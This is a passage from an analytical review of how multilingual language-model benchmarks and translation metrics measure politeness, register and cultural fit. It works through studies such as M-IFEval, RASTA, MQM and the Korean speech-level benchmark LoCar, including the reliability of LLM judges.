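So the figure of 7 to 22 percent applies to some models in some languages and should not be used as a general correction factor. The models date mostly from 2024, and newer ones may handle clumsy prompts better. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of cultural references, because the localized items included other human corrections. Zeng and colleagues list keywords, closing phrases and text for the model to repeat among the parts that translation often broke. If a required keyword is garbled, a model can fail because of the error in the prompt. Correcting the keyword would raise the score even if the cultural reference, such as the child celebrating Thanksgiving, stayed in the story.

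### Translated questions against native ones

A question on US accounting still tests knowledge of US accounting after it is correctly translated into Swahili. Singh and colleagues had 2,850 MMLU questions reviewed by 200 annotators, who marked 28 percent as culturally sensitive, meaning that they required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. Of the culture tags, 86.5 percent were Western, and of the region tags, 84.9 percent were North America or Europe. About half a percent of the culturally sensitive questions required knowledge of dialect alone.

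The sensitive questions also changed the ranking of the 14 models tested. On average across languages, the ranking on these questions showed 5.7 changes from the ranking on the whole sample, compared with 3.4 for the remaining questions. Singh and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report the two subsets separately, which seems right. But the gap is this large partly because the remaining questions make up 72 percent of the sample, so their ranking is bound to resemble the ranking on the whole. The sensitive questions also come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, and some models may be better at those subjects.

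For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 locally relevant questions in each of 31 languages and had people translate questions into and out of English. The best models' scores on local questions and on questions translated from English could differ by more than 20 points. Whether the questions were local or translated also changed which languages seemed difficult. Since people did the translating, machine translation errors are unlikely to explain these differences.

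*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed non-English benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024. It compared benchmark results with human judgments, because a higher or lower score does not show which test is better. Localized benchmarks aligned with local people's judgments at 0.68, and translated ones at 0.47.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, object that this comparison does not control for general ability. Strong models tend to be strong everywhere, so two tests can rank models alike without measuring the same thing. In their own study they gave 29 models a machine-translated MMLU and native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, seven pairings in all. For each pairing they first predicted the native score from two background facts, and then added the translated score:

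Step 1: native score predicted from model size and reading score in the language

Step 2: native score predicted from model size, reading score and translated MMLU score

If adding the translated score does not improve the prediction, the translated test tells us nothing more about performance on the native one. For a collection of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, adding the translated score explained a further 12.8 percent of the variation between models. For SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Thellmann and colleagues class four of the seven pairings as robust, two as marginal and one, SwedishFacts, as null.

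Local content alone does not explain the pattern, because a quiz from Norway's public broadcaster, full of questions about Norwegian culture and current affairs, is among the four robust cases. SwedishFacts was also the only test without multiple-choice options, so its format may partly explain its result. A translated test can probably substitute for a native one when both cover similar material, such as school subjects.

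The objection weakens the evidence from Wu and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. General ability would raise both figures, so it explains the difference between 0.68 and 0.47 only if localized benchmarks measure general ability better than translated ones do. Nobody has ruled that out. Thellmann and colleagues compare one test with another rather than with people's opinions of the answers.

### Requirements about tone and address

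The exam and quiz questions in these comparisons test what a model knows, and a model can choose an answer without addressing anyone. Instruction-following tests have more room for politeness, because a prompt can specify how the reply should be written. Zeng and colleagues report results for 22 kinds of requirement, along with changes of letter case. The requirements concern punctuation, opening and closing words, keywords, placeholders, postscripts, titles, lists, sections, length and the language of the reply, but none concerns the person who will read it.

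Politeness enters Marco-Bench-MIF through the prompts. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly localize surface features like date formats, with a few finer adaptations such as Japanese politeness strategies. These adaptations change how the prompts address the model, but the checker has no rule about how the model should speak to others.

Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *M-IFEval*, took a different approach to making IFEval multilingual. They covered only French, Japanese and Spanish, put a native speaker in charge of each, and added 22 requirements specific to those languages. In Japanese, OpenAI's o1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 84.8 to 81.2 percent on the requirements shared with the English test, but Sonnet led by 70.5 to 61.4 percent on the language-specific ones. Most of the Japanese additions are about script, such as writing without any katakana, the characters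 used for foreign words.

Two of the 22 involve politeness. A French requirement, used in 11 prompts, is to address the user directly and informally, which means using *tu* instead of *vous*. The eight models complied 90.9 percent of the time. A Japanese requirement, used in 7 prompts, is to end every sentence politely, with *desu* or *masu*. The models complied in 19 of 56 replies, or 33.9 percent.

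The Japanese rule covers every sentence, so a reply that a Japanese reader would find perfectly polite fails if even one sentence ends in a noun. The low Japanese figure therefore does not mean that two-thirds of the replies were rude. In both languages, the prompt specifies which form to use and leaves no social judgment to the model, so the two requirements test only pragmalinguistic knowledge.

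*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards testing register. Its prompts, in English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, can specify a writing style, tone, emotion, role or setting. In one example, the model has to answer as a parent explaining to a child whether food dropped on the floor is safe to eat within five seconds. The prompt specifies the speaker and listener but not the wording, so the model has to work out how a parent would talk to a child. Of all the constraints in the three benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing whether a reply suits its addressee.

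The grading misses most of this. GPT-4o wrote the constraints in English, Google Translate translated the prompts into the other five languages, and GPT-4o then judged the replies using yes-or-no questions in English. One question might be whether the reply takes the perspective of a parent. Hindi has three words for "you", and a parent would normally use one of the two familiar ones with a child, but a reply that used the formal one could still pass. To keep the test comparable across all six languages, Li and colleagues also excluded constraints that depend on the features of one language. That is reasonable, but it rules out any explicit requirement about a Hindi pronoun or an honorific ending.

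In a sample of 360 replies, human annotators agreed with 94.7 percent of GPT-4o's judgments. This is limited evidence that GPT-4o judged tone correctly, because the annotators could see its comments and, according to Li and colleagues, were not native speakers of Russian, Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. From English to the languages with less training data, scores fell most for style and situation, at least for the two weaker of the three models examined closely. Tone may suffer first when a model is poor at a language, but English yes-or-no questions can't show what was wrong with the tone.

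A localized item based on the reminder to Kenji Tanaka might ask, in natural Japanese, for a message to a senior client that uses the word for "meeting" twice and contains no commas. Careful localization would keep models from losing marks over a garbled keyword, but a reply in plain style could still score 100 percent.

An evaluator could fix part of this with an existing check. M-IFEval's program can look for *desu* and *masu* whether or not the prompt asks for them. If the evaluator deleted that instruction but kept the words "senior client", the check would test whether the model had inferred that politeness was due, although the requirement that every sentence use these endings would need loosening. The check would still pass a command with a polite ending, which only a person or an LLM judge could flag.

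## Politeness lost in translation, and translation scores that miss it

An American student writes to her professor and uses his first name, meaning to be polite. A language model translates the message into Japanese and keeps the first name. The Japanese reader finds it slightly rude, because students in Japan are not expected to call professors by their first names. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish intended style, which the writer means to convey, from interpreted style, which the reader perceives. The two can differ even when every word of the translation is accurate.

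A stronger model did much the same with office email. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from American employees to a supervisor. When simply asked to translate into Japanese, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added the respectful suffix *-san* or *-sama*. "Hi Kenji" would become something like "Kenji-sama", which is still too familiar. When the prompt described the reader as a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite, respectful tone, the model switched to family names. It used a family name with a job title, as in "Director Tanaka", only when the prompt explained Japanese business etiquette in detail.

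Five emails are a small sample, and the second prompt both identified the reader and explicitly asked for politeness. Still, GPT-4.5 could evidently produce the right forms of address but did not use them until the second prompt. The plain request for one of the emails did contain a cue about who was senior, because it asked for more time on a report that the reader had assigned.

### A politeness scorer for each language

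Havaldar and colleagues measured how much politeness changes in translation, starting from discussions between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Native speakers of each language had rated the politeness of these texts, and the researchers put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, "This has already been debated to death" is rated 0.024, while "Oh I believe this was already debated!" is rated 0.465.

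Havaldar and colleagues then trained a separate scorer for each language, using copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The Japanese scorer learned only from Japanese ratings, so that English ideas of politeness would not influence it. To test a translation from English into Japanese, they applied the English scorer to the original and the Japanese scorer to the translation. Ideally the two scores would be equal. Because that rarely happens, they measured style alignment as a correlation over many texts:

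A(English, Japanese) = r(politeness of the English texts, politeness of their Japanese translations)

The correlation r is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Havaldar and colleagues also applied the method to the intimacy of social media posts and the formality of answers on a question-and-answer site.

Google Translate did best, with an average alignment of 0.58 across languages and styles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 11B were close behind, while the smaller NLLB-1.3B and Gemma 7B did much worse. Alignment was generally lowest for translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. These systems are old (the language models date from 2024 or earlier), so 0.58 is not a good estimate for current ones.

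The method also has a limit that newer models would not remove, because the scorers receive only the text and no information about who is writing to whom. A scorer trained on Wikipedia discussions cannot tell that the "David" in a message is a professor, so it could easily miss the mistake that opens the study. In Leech and Larina's terms, it measures absolute politeness, not whether the politeness suits the relationship.

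### A perfect correlation can hide flat or rude translations

Correlation is also a looser standard than equality. In this invented example, one system makes every message nearly neutral and another makes every message ruder by the same amount:

| Message | English original | Flattened translation | Ruder translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry complaint | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Plain question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
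| Warm thanks | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with original | | 1 | 1 |

The first system shrinks the differences between messages to a sixth of their original size. The angry complaint and the warm thanks sound almost alike, but alignment is perfect because the scores still lie on a straight line. The second system also gets a perfect score, although every message comes out ruder than the writer intended. A translator that was consistently too familiar would have this fault. An evaluator could catch it by reporting the average difference between the original's score and the translation's, if 0.5 means about the same in both languages.

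Havaldar and colleagues compared the politeness scores of texts by native speakers with those of English texts translated into the same language. The translations' scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.17 compared with 0.23 for native Spanish texts, 0.09 compared with 0.20 for Japanese, and 0.13 compared with 0.20 for Chinese. They conclude that translation pushes politeness towards neutral. In one of their examples, native speakers rated an irritated Japanese comment at 0.25, but GPT-4's plain English translation scored 0.57.

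The scorers themselves may account for part of this narrowing. A model that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to stay near the middle, so its scores vary less than the ratings do. The Japanese scorer's typical error was 0.16, which is large next to a native spread of 0.20. If the native figures are human ratings and the translated figures are scorer predictions, a well-calibrated scorer would produce a narrower spread even for texts that nobody had translated:

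√(0.20² − 0.16²) = 0.12

The same calculation gives about 0.16 for Spanish and 0.14 for Chinese, close to the 0.17 and 0.13 reported for translations. Only the Japanese figure, 0.09, is clearly lower. If the scorers produced both sets of figures, this objection no longer applies.

Better evidence of flattening comes from a comparison in which the same scorers graded two sets of GPT-4 translations, one from a plain prompt and one from a method designed to preserve style. The style-preserving method raised the spread of scores from 0.14 to 0.18 in Spanish, from 0.10 to 0.13 in Japanese and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Chinese, so the plain translations were flatter than they had to be.

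### GEMBA, CometKiwi and the RASTA repair

Developers usually compare translation systems using automatic metrics. Havaldar and colleagues tested two that don't need a human reference translation. CometKiwi is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of quality from the source text and its translation. GEMBA uses a large language model to grade the translation. The two metrics correlated well with each other, at 0.65 to 0.89 depending on the translation system. But neither had a significant positive correlation with style alignment for any system, and several correlations were negative.

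Such metrics are also only rough guides to general quality. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared a range of them with human scores in many languages and reports an average correlation of 0.35 for CometKiwi, which rose to 0.40 after an adjustment for translations into the wrong language. A metric that often fails to penalize output in the wrong language is unlikely to detect reliably when a translation uses the wrong form of address.

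The method that widened the spread of politeness is called RASTA, short for Retrieval-Augmented Stylistic Alignment. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place each text at a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. For a polite English message going into Japanese, it works as follows:

1. Find the average position of polite texts by Japanese writers.
2. Find the average position of Japanese translations of polite English texts.
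3. Subtract the second position from the first, which gives the shift that would make a translation resemble native Japanese.
4. Apply this shift to the embedding of the new message and retrieve the five closest Japanese texts.
5. Give the model these five texts as examples, together with the message's politeness score, and ask for a translation at the same level.

Havaldar and colleagues compared RASTA with a plain request and with a prompt that told the model to preserve politeness. GPT-4's results for politeness into Japanese were:

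| Prompt | Style alignment | CometKiwi | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.39 | 0.80 | 94.66 |
| Instruction to preserve politeness | 0.55 | 0.80 | 95.13 |
| RASTA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 94.83 |

A developer who looked only at the two metrics would see no reason to choose RASTA. About half of the gain in alignment came from telling the model to preserve politeness.

The 0.70 probably overstates the improvement. The prompt includes a politeness score, and its examples come from the same collection that trained the Japanese scorer, so RASTA helps the model match that particular scorer's standard. Human preferences were less decisive. Three bilingual annotators per language compared RASTA with the instruction to preserve style, on 30 texts each. For Japanese politeness, the majority preferred RASTA on 18 of the 30 texts, when chance would give about 15. Across Spanish, Chinese and Japanese,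 the majority preferred it 61 percent of the time, and the annotators' choices correlated only weakly (0.17).

The standard metrics remain useful for checking content. When Havaldar and colleagues used RASTA with Llama 3.2, style alignment in translations into Japanese rose from 0.38 to 0.55, but the GEMBA score fell from 88 to 83. The model had been copying information from the examples into its translations, which would not have been apparent from style alignment alone.

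### Good metric scores and failed conversations

Style alignment is one figure for a whole set of texts, so it cannot show how often a metric scores an individual translation highly despite the wrong tone. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, counted such cases for newer systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. They built 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles, with translations between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean.

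Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 16 yes-or-no questions for each scenario, then used them to judge each translation. Some check whether the meaning is right, others whether the line still works as, say, an apology, and the rest whether its register, honorifics and handling of face suit the relationship. In one Indonesian line, the speaker tells someone called Zhiya that they cannot change the past. Google Translate's Korean version scored 0.895 on CometKiwi, which put it in the top quarter, but it passed only 2 of its 23 questions because the scene called for warmth and the Korean was cold.

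All ten systems did best on meaning, worse on conversational function and worst on social fit. For translations into Korean, the average pass rates on these questions were 83, 67 and 56 percent respectively. Haznitrama and Oh also compared the checklist with four metrics, including CometKiwi and a version of GEMBA. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that each metric ranked in its top quarter, 10 to 12 percent met 60 percent or less of their checklist criteria. Of those ranked in the bottom quarter, 62 to 70 percent met at least 90 percent of their criteria. For the two strongest systems, the metrics' scores had almost no correlation with the checklist results.

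So if the judge is sound, the metrics still have the blind spot that Havaldar and colleagues found, even with newer systems. Gemini wrote the questions, graded the answers and was also one of the systems tested, though comparisons with other judges gave no sign that it favoured its own translations. Native speakers agreed with 75 percent of its verdicts (kappa 0.40), but they could not see the source text. Their ratings suggest that Gemini scored translations into Indonesian, Korean and Bengali 12 to 19 points too low, and that it was harsher on function and social fit than on meaning, so the real drop from meaning to social fit is probably smaller than reported.

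The comparison between types of system is also unfair, because the language models received a description of the scene, while Google Translate and two other dedicated translation systems received only the line.

Haznitrama and Oh tested the effect of context and instructions on about 1,090 difficult scenarios, with seven language models:

| Instructions to the model | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Translate literally, no context | 36.4% |
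| Translate literally, with the scene described | 40.3% |
| Follow a specification of purpose, audience and tone | 49.0% |
| Adapt freely, with guidance on culture | 51.3% |

The scene alone added only four points, but the first two prompts also included an instruction not to adapt tone or register. Much of the later gain may come from removing that instruction. The experiment does not show how well these models would use the scene if the prompt didn't mention adaptation at all, which is closer to what an ordinary user types.

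*BaatCheet* (2026), a collection of translated dialogues in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, warns that automatic metrics do not fully capture the use of honorific pronouns. It supplements them with native-speaking linguists' ratings of the naturalness and informality of whole dialogues.

### "Be My Cheese?": human ratings of idioms and puns

Native speakers can judge tone directly, but their average ratings still depend on the texts they read. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) recruited 75 raters, five for each of 15 languages, to assess seven models' translations of five marketing emails. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, all of which now have successors. The title comes from a cheese shop's Valentine's Day pun, "Will you brie mine?", which models often translated as "be my cheese".

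Raters scored translations from 0 (serious failures) to 3 (nearly perfect). Overall quality averaged 1.68, between "imperfect but not terrible" and "mostly good with small issues". GPT-5 had the highest average, 2.10, and Aya Expanse 8B the lowest, 1.09. The raters also graded 25 phrases from the emails. References to holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts such as "koozies" (foam sleeves for drinks) 2.19, while idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. Raters agreed moderately on the phrases (alpha of 0.45) and least on puns (0.31).

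Raters scored every model higher for appropriateness to the audience than for overall quality. The averages were 2.02 and 1.68, and for GPT-5 they were 2.38 and 2.10. The gap may exist because raters gave the overall mark last and were told to take their phrase ratings into account, so a failed pun could lower the overall mark even if the email addressed the customer suitably.

The low overall score is therefore weak evidence of impoliteness. The audience score is not strong evidence of politeness either, because the emails are advertisements from a company to an unknown customer. Nobody in them asks a superior for a favour or turns down an invitation. A deodorant email opens with "Hey [NAME]", which would be a good test of address in Japanese or Korean, but that greeting is not among the 25 phrases. The benchmark tests figurative language far more than politeness.

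Its phrase averages also leave out phrases that a model kept in English, which is one of several ways a score can miss failures. Models left idioms untranslated more often than any other type of phrase, and the 1.65 covers only the idioms they attempted. Van Doren and colleagues write that they also left untranslated phrases out of their main statistical model. However, that model has 13,125 observations, exactly the number of ratings that 75 people would give to 25 phrases from seven language models. The published coefficients also include a boundary between "serious failures" and "segment not translated", as if the second were the lowest grade, so it is unclear how the main analysis treated these phrases. Counting them all as failures would also be wrong, because "Zoom call" may be fine in English, while "the cat's pajamas" would baffle the reader.

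Yuan, Ye and colleagues' *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar emphasis. They had GPT-5-nano score translations of sentences from novels on five dimensions, including cultural adaptation. They illustrate this with a Chinese saying about the warlord Cao Cao, who arrives as soon as someone mentions him, and the English equivalent, "speak of the devil". GPT-5-nano's rankings matched human rankings least well on cultural adaptation (0.39, where 1 is a perfect match).

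### Where MQM puts a politeness error

Professional reviewers often use a more detailed system, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of error types with a method for turning errors into a score. A reviewer marks each error in a translation and records its type and severity. MQM grew out of an EU-funded project and first appeared in 2014. WMT, the annual machine translation competition, has used it for human evaluation since 2021.

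Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the current version, which has seven main dimensions. Three of them matter for localization. The definitions here follow Smartling's *What is MQM*, a help page from a translation software company, and the examples come from the reminder to Kenji Tanaka:

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible error in the reminder |
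|---|---|---|
| Locale conventions | Local content and format rules for items of data | The date in American order |
| Style | Breaches of a style guide, or unsuitable language style | A bare command to bring the figures |
| Audience appropriateness | Content unsuitable for the target locale or readers | "Hi Kenji" to a senior client |

An earlier list from a W3C group shows how narrow the first category is. Its locale conventions cover keyboard shortcuts and the formats of postal addresses, dates, currencies, measurements and telephone numbers. References to a particular culture belong to a separate branch. LILT, another translation company, lists register under style.

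The line between style errors and audience errors is less clear. One reviewer might mark "Hi Kenji" as the wrong register, and another might mark it as unsuitable for the reader. An evaluator counting politeness errors would have to look in both categories and exclude other errors, such as breaches of a company's style guide.

Organizations also choose which error types to include and how heavily to weight them. A 500-word letter might contain a minor date error worth 1 penalty point and two major politeness errors worth 5 points each. With a simple score that subtracts penalty points per 100 words from 100, the result depends on the selection:

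All three dimensions: 100 − (11 / 500 × 100) = 97.8

Locale conventions only: 100 − (1 / 500 × 100) = 99.8

The second score leaves out the politeness errors. The first includes them but still looks excellent, because the penalty is spread over 500 words. Tanaka might take offense at the first line and stop reading. Separate totals for each error type would show the problem better than either score.

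Short messages are especially hard to grade reliably. Lommel and colleagues argue that even trained reviewers will disagree about individual sentences, because language is ambiguous, and that ratings become stable only above about 200 sentences. They consider automatic scores for single sentences too unreliable to use. This makes politeness hard to evaluate, because one greeting can determine how a whole message comes across, and an email may contain only five sentences. Evaluators could collect enough sentences by combining many short messages, but an average score would not show whether one particular greeting was rude.

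Some of this disagreement comes from missing information. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *MQM*, give the example of translating from English, which has a single level of grammatical register, into Korean, which has many. If the client has not specified a level, reasonable reviewers can disagree about which one is right. A client can prevent the dispute by asking for formal Korean, but then the translator no longer has to judge which level suits the social situation.

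## Korean speech levels in an in-car assistant

A carmaker, too, can specify how formal its assistant's Korean should be. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, tested how well language models keep to such an instruction. The team, from the Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW, assigned each answer a speech level, one of the fixed grades of politeness that Korean marks at the end of a sentence. They used three levels. A low-fuel warning could take any of them:

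| Speech level | "The fuel is low" | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo*, formal and polite | *Yeollyoga bujokhamnida* | First meetings and formal reports; in a car, greetings and safety alerts |
| *Haeyo*, informal and polite | *Yeollyoga bujokhaeyo* | Most everyday conversation; in a car, routine help with navigation or music |
| *Hae*, casual | *Yeollyoga bujokhae* | Close friends and family; in a car, a highly personalized assistant |

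Korean has more levels than these. *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) counts six, two of which are becoming rarer. The right level depends on closeness and formality as well as rank. According to Asia Society's *Understanding the Korean Language*, a mother and daughter may use casual speech with each other because they are close, despite their difference in status. Children already use *haeyo* and *hae* in kindergarten, but Koreans learn the most formal endings later, in the military and at work.

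*Hapsyo* and *haeyo* are both polite, so a driver who hears one instead of the other is unlikely to feel insulted, though the car may sound stiffer or chattier than its maker intended. Addressing a new owner in *hae*, however, would be rude.

### Keeping to an assigned level

LoCar covers two uses of an assistant, answering questions about the car from its manual and helping with navigation. Of its 13 measures, three are the speech levels and one is conciseness. The other nine concern dialogue, such as whether the model understands a driver who describes a function without naming it, or whether it asks for clarification when a request is unclear.

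Jeong and colleagues sampled 50 items for each dialogue measure and randomly assigned each item one of the three speech levels, which they specified in the prompt. Some measures apply to both uses, and the published scores suggest 50 items for each use, or about 600 answers per model. If all the answers counted towards speech level, each model gave roughly 200 at each level. Chance could then explain differences of a few points between models, but not of 20 or 30.

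Like the two politeness requirements in M-IFEval, the test therefore measures whether a model can use a specified form, not whether it can choose the right one. This is sensible for a carmaker, which decides how its assistant should sound and wants it to stay that way. But a model with a perfect score might still not know to switch from *haeyo* to *hapsyo* for a safety alert. Some tests in Bangla do require the model to choose the form from the situation.

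### Good comprehension, unstable endings

Five of the 11 models, the last five in the table, are from Korean companies. The comprehension column averages three LoCar scores: two for understanding indirect requests, one in each use, and one for taking account of context in navigation.

| Model | *Hapsyo* | *Haeyo* | *Hae* | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
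| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| HCX-007 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| HCX-DASH-002 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Kanana 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
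| Solar Pro 3 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

(The averages here come from the 11 rows. Those printed in *LoCar* are slightly higher for the speech levels, at 0.66, 0.55 and 0.87.)

HCX-007 understood nearly every request but kept to the assigned polite level less than a quarter of the time. On comprehension alone, it ranks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The lowest average is for *haeyo*, the level Koreans use most.

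Jeong and colleagues report that models frequently confused the two polite levels, and the direction seems to vary by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to *haeyo* far better than to *hapsyo*, while Solar Pro 3 did the reverse. Each may default to one polite level. HCX-007 and Kanana did badly on both, as one would expect of models that mix the two within an answer.

The five models trained by Korean companies averaged 0.27 on *haeyo*, against 0.64 for the other six, and also did worse on the other two levels. But some of the Korean models are small, so the comparison cannot separate knowledge of Korean from general ability to follow instructions. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all have successors, which may do better.

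The scoring is also strict. As with the Japanese politeness requirement in M-IFEval, one sentence at the wrong level fails the whole answer. Suppose a model gets the level right in 90 percent of its sentences and its errors are independent. In answers of five sentences, its score would be:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So an average of 0.47 does not mean that the models got half their sentences wrong, or that a Korean listener would object to every failed answer. According to Byon, Koreans frequently mix the formal and polite levels, even in formal settings, and the *haeyo* endings make the conversation sound less formal. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written Korean, lists the share of *hapsyo* sentences and the variety of speech levels as possible clues. An assistant that never varied its level would satisfy LoCar but might sound less human. The low scores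 are good evidence that models depart from a specification, but much weaker evidence that drivers would find them impolite.

### Judges with the same weakness

Jeong and colleagues first tried using LLM judges to grade whether the endings in each answer matched the required speech level. To test the judges' reliability, they had three annotators label each of 803 answers across all the measures, 251 of which concerned speech levels, and took the majority label. They then compared eight candidate judges with these human labels.

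Averaged over the eight judges and the three levels, the judges alone agreed with people on 0.69 of the labels. When Jeong and colleagues added a program that checks sentence endings, agreement rose to 0.94. These are raw shares, not corrected for chance, so it helps to compare them with a judge that approves everything:

| Assigned level | Answers labelled | At the right level | Agreement if a judge always said yes | Average judge alone | Average judge with the program |
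|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hae* | 101 | 70 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| *Haeyo* | 96 | 56 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| *Hapsyo* | 54 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

For *hapsyo*, a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 33 times out of 54, or 0.61, which beats the average judge.

Three judges, Claude 3 Haiku, Kanana and HCX-DASH-002, each scored 0.39 on *hapsyo*, probably because they accepted all 54 answers, though Jeong and colleagues do not say so. All three reached 1.00 when the program was added, so they must have accepted all 21 correct answers at that stage. If they also accepted those 21 when working alone, they must have accepted all 33 wrong answers too, because rejecting any of them would have raised their score above 21 out of 54.

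The same reasoning suggests that GPT-5 mini, which scored 0.48 alone and 1.00 with the program, caught only about five of the 33. Yet Jeong and colleagues gave the judges a list of *haeyo* endings that should fail a *hapsyo* answer, and told them to check every sentence. The judges may have been responding to whether an answer was polite, and *haeyo* is also polite.

The overall figure of 0.69 includes some weak judges that Jeong and colleagues did not use. The three they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.1, averaged 0.79 on the three levels without the program and 0.94 with it. The improvement is smaller for these three but still substantial.

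The judges' confusion matters so much because the tested models share it. If a model answers in *haeyo* when the prompt requires *hapsyo*, a judge that cannot tell the two levels apart will pass the answer. A model that made this mistake every time would score 0 percent with a careful human reader and 100 percent with Claude 3 Haiku, if Haiku does accept everything. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in tests of other abilities. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers correct when they would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

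Jeong and colleagues had their three chosen judges vote, partly to reduce such bias. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and concluded that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for correlated votes gives the same result:

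effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With the same correlation, three judges would be worth about 2.1 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even more overlap among nine leading models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth about two independent votes, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Neither study tested Korean speech levels, so the exact figures may not apply to LoCar, but adding judges that also confuse *haeyo* with *hapsyo* would not fix the confusion.

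### A program that checks the ending

Jeong and colleagues instead put a grammatical check before the vote:

1. GPT-4o mini splits the answer into sentences.
2. A program compares the ending of each sentence with the assigned level. A clear mismatch in any sentence fails the answer.
3. The three judges assess the answers that pass, and the majority decides.

If the prompt assigns *hapsyo* and the model outputs *bujokhaeyo*, the program detects *-yo* and fails the answer before it reaches any judge. The program also makes mistakes, but for different reasons than the judges do. With the check in place, the panel of three agreed with the human labels on 94% of the *hae* answers, 93% of the *haeyo* answers and all 54 *hapsyo* answers.

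The results for *hapsyo* suggest that the judges were unnecessary there. If Claude 3 Haiku accepted every answer, its perfect score with the program was the program's own score, and a judge could only lower it. DeepSeek V3.1 reached only 0.87 with the program, so of the 54 answers, it must have rejected about seven that the program had correctly passed.

Two of the final judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, were also among the 11 tested models, and Gemini had the best speech-level scores overall. A judge cannot pass an answer that the program has failed, which limits how much it can favour its own answers. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to explain Gemini's lead on the two polite levels. It could matter more for *hae*, where scoring relies less on the program.

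The reason is in the endings that *LoCar* prints as typical of each level:

| Level | Typical endings |
|---|---|
| *Hae* | *-eo*, *-hae*, *-ya*, *-da*, *-kka* |
| *Haeyo* | *-yo* |
| *Hapsyo* | *-o*, *-da*, *-kka* |

The *haeyo* list is the only one that doesn't overlap with another. The formal warning *bujokhamnida* ends in *-da*, which is also on the *hae* list, so a program that followed the printed lists would accept a formal answer when the prompt assigned *hae*, leaving the judges to catch the error. The program would also accept *bujokhada*, the plain form common in books and newspapers, as either formal or *hae*, although the judges are instructed to count such plain endings as errors.

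This fits the results, since the check improved agreement least for *hae*. The actual program may use longer endings than the printed ones. If it doesn't, replacing *-da* with *-mnida* and *-kka* with *-mnikka* in the *hapsyo* list, and removing both from the *hae* list, would fix most of the overlap.

### How far to trust the 0.94

The figure of 0.94 depends on a small set of labels. Even a perfect score on 54 answers is compatible with a true error rate of about 5 percent, and only 21 of the 54 were examples of correct *hapsyo*. Jeong and colleagues also added the program after seeing the judges fail during calibration. If they used the same answers to design the check and to measure it, the result will be somewhat too good.

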